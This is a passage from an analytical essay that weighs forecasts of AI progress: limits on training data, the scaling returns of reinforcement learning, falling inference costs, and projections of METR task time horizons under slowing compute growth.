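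Developers can train on the same text more than once. An experiment that Nesov cites found that repeating data about five times was almost as good as having five times as much unique data, and that repetition remained somewhat useful up to about 15 times. A hundred trillion tokens repeated 14 times would just meet the larger requirement, though probably with poor results. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a milder forecast, in which a 2028 run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP has 4.5 times too little data. Its guess is that the shortage would cut the gain in effective compute relative to 2026 from 30-fold to about 20-fold.

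The other reason is that reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. One study gave models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when they had a few attempts, but the original models overtook them between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training made good answers more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

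A commenter replied that this could still lead to lasting progress. If a trained model finds good answers more reliably, developers can use those answers to pretrain a better model, then repeat the process. That seems most plausible in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nesov did not expect reinforcement learning to fail, but he said he could not rule out the long slowdown.

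Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, is more pessimistic about reinforcement learning. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he compares two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times as much compute for thinking at inference, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

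This poor return mattered little while reinforcement learning cost far less than pretraining. Once the two cost the same, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord roughly estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no developer could afford.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also expected new data centres to open in 2026, and thought heavier spending on inference could keep raising scores on tests that ignore cost. He added that scaling might become about half as important as before, but said the dynamics were too complicated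 to forecast precisely.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and the slopes come from only a few data points. In another study, a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope, although at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a minor cost.

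The reply also disputes how long inference costs will remain a burden. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same share, at about a third of the cost. Some of this decline may come from models that do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

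Falling costs help users who can wait, but they do not make the first model to reach a new level cheaper to train or run. Ord's date is therefore still plausible, but only if pretraining no longer offers good returns. If Anthropic did pretrain a model with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, at least one leading developer thought a larger run was worth paying for.

### From training compute to the length of tasks

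A date for a training run is not a date for a capability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Whitfill and colleagues tried to make the connection with their model of METR's time horizon, in which the length of task that AI systems can complete grows in proportion to compute:

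future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

All growth rates here are logarithmic. For 2018 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's models and their own estimates of its research and training compute. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported, and assumed that the cost of compute would keep falling at its historical rate. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its earlier pace until about 2028, then more slowly.

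The slowdown delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves three years from now, a milestone that was four years away will take five, since only the last year of progress slows down, and one that was six years away will take nine.

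When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, the result changed only slightly, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns had a larger effect. Tests on families of models tentatively suggested that extra compute helps less at larger scales, and allowing for this increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

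METR's researchers expected a smaller effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms will partly compensate. It also predicts that AI research will probably be substantially automated once horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up progress towards one-month horizons. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such acceleration.

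Progress is already ahead of the 2029 baseline. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, close to the most METR's tasks can measure reliably. A one-month task takes a person about 167 working hours, which is about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a model would reach that length around spring 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projected compute growth starts to slow.

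Recent progress also fits the model poorly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, less than half the earlier doubling time, but the growth rate of compute did not double over the same period. Reinforcement learning may have provided a one-off gain, or algorithms may depend less on compute than the model assumes. Either way, the projected four-year delay in reaching a one-month horizon now looks too long. Delays in reaching much longer tasks, or tasks that require high reliability, remain more plausible because more of that progress would have to come after 2028.
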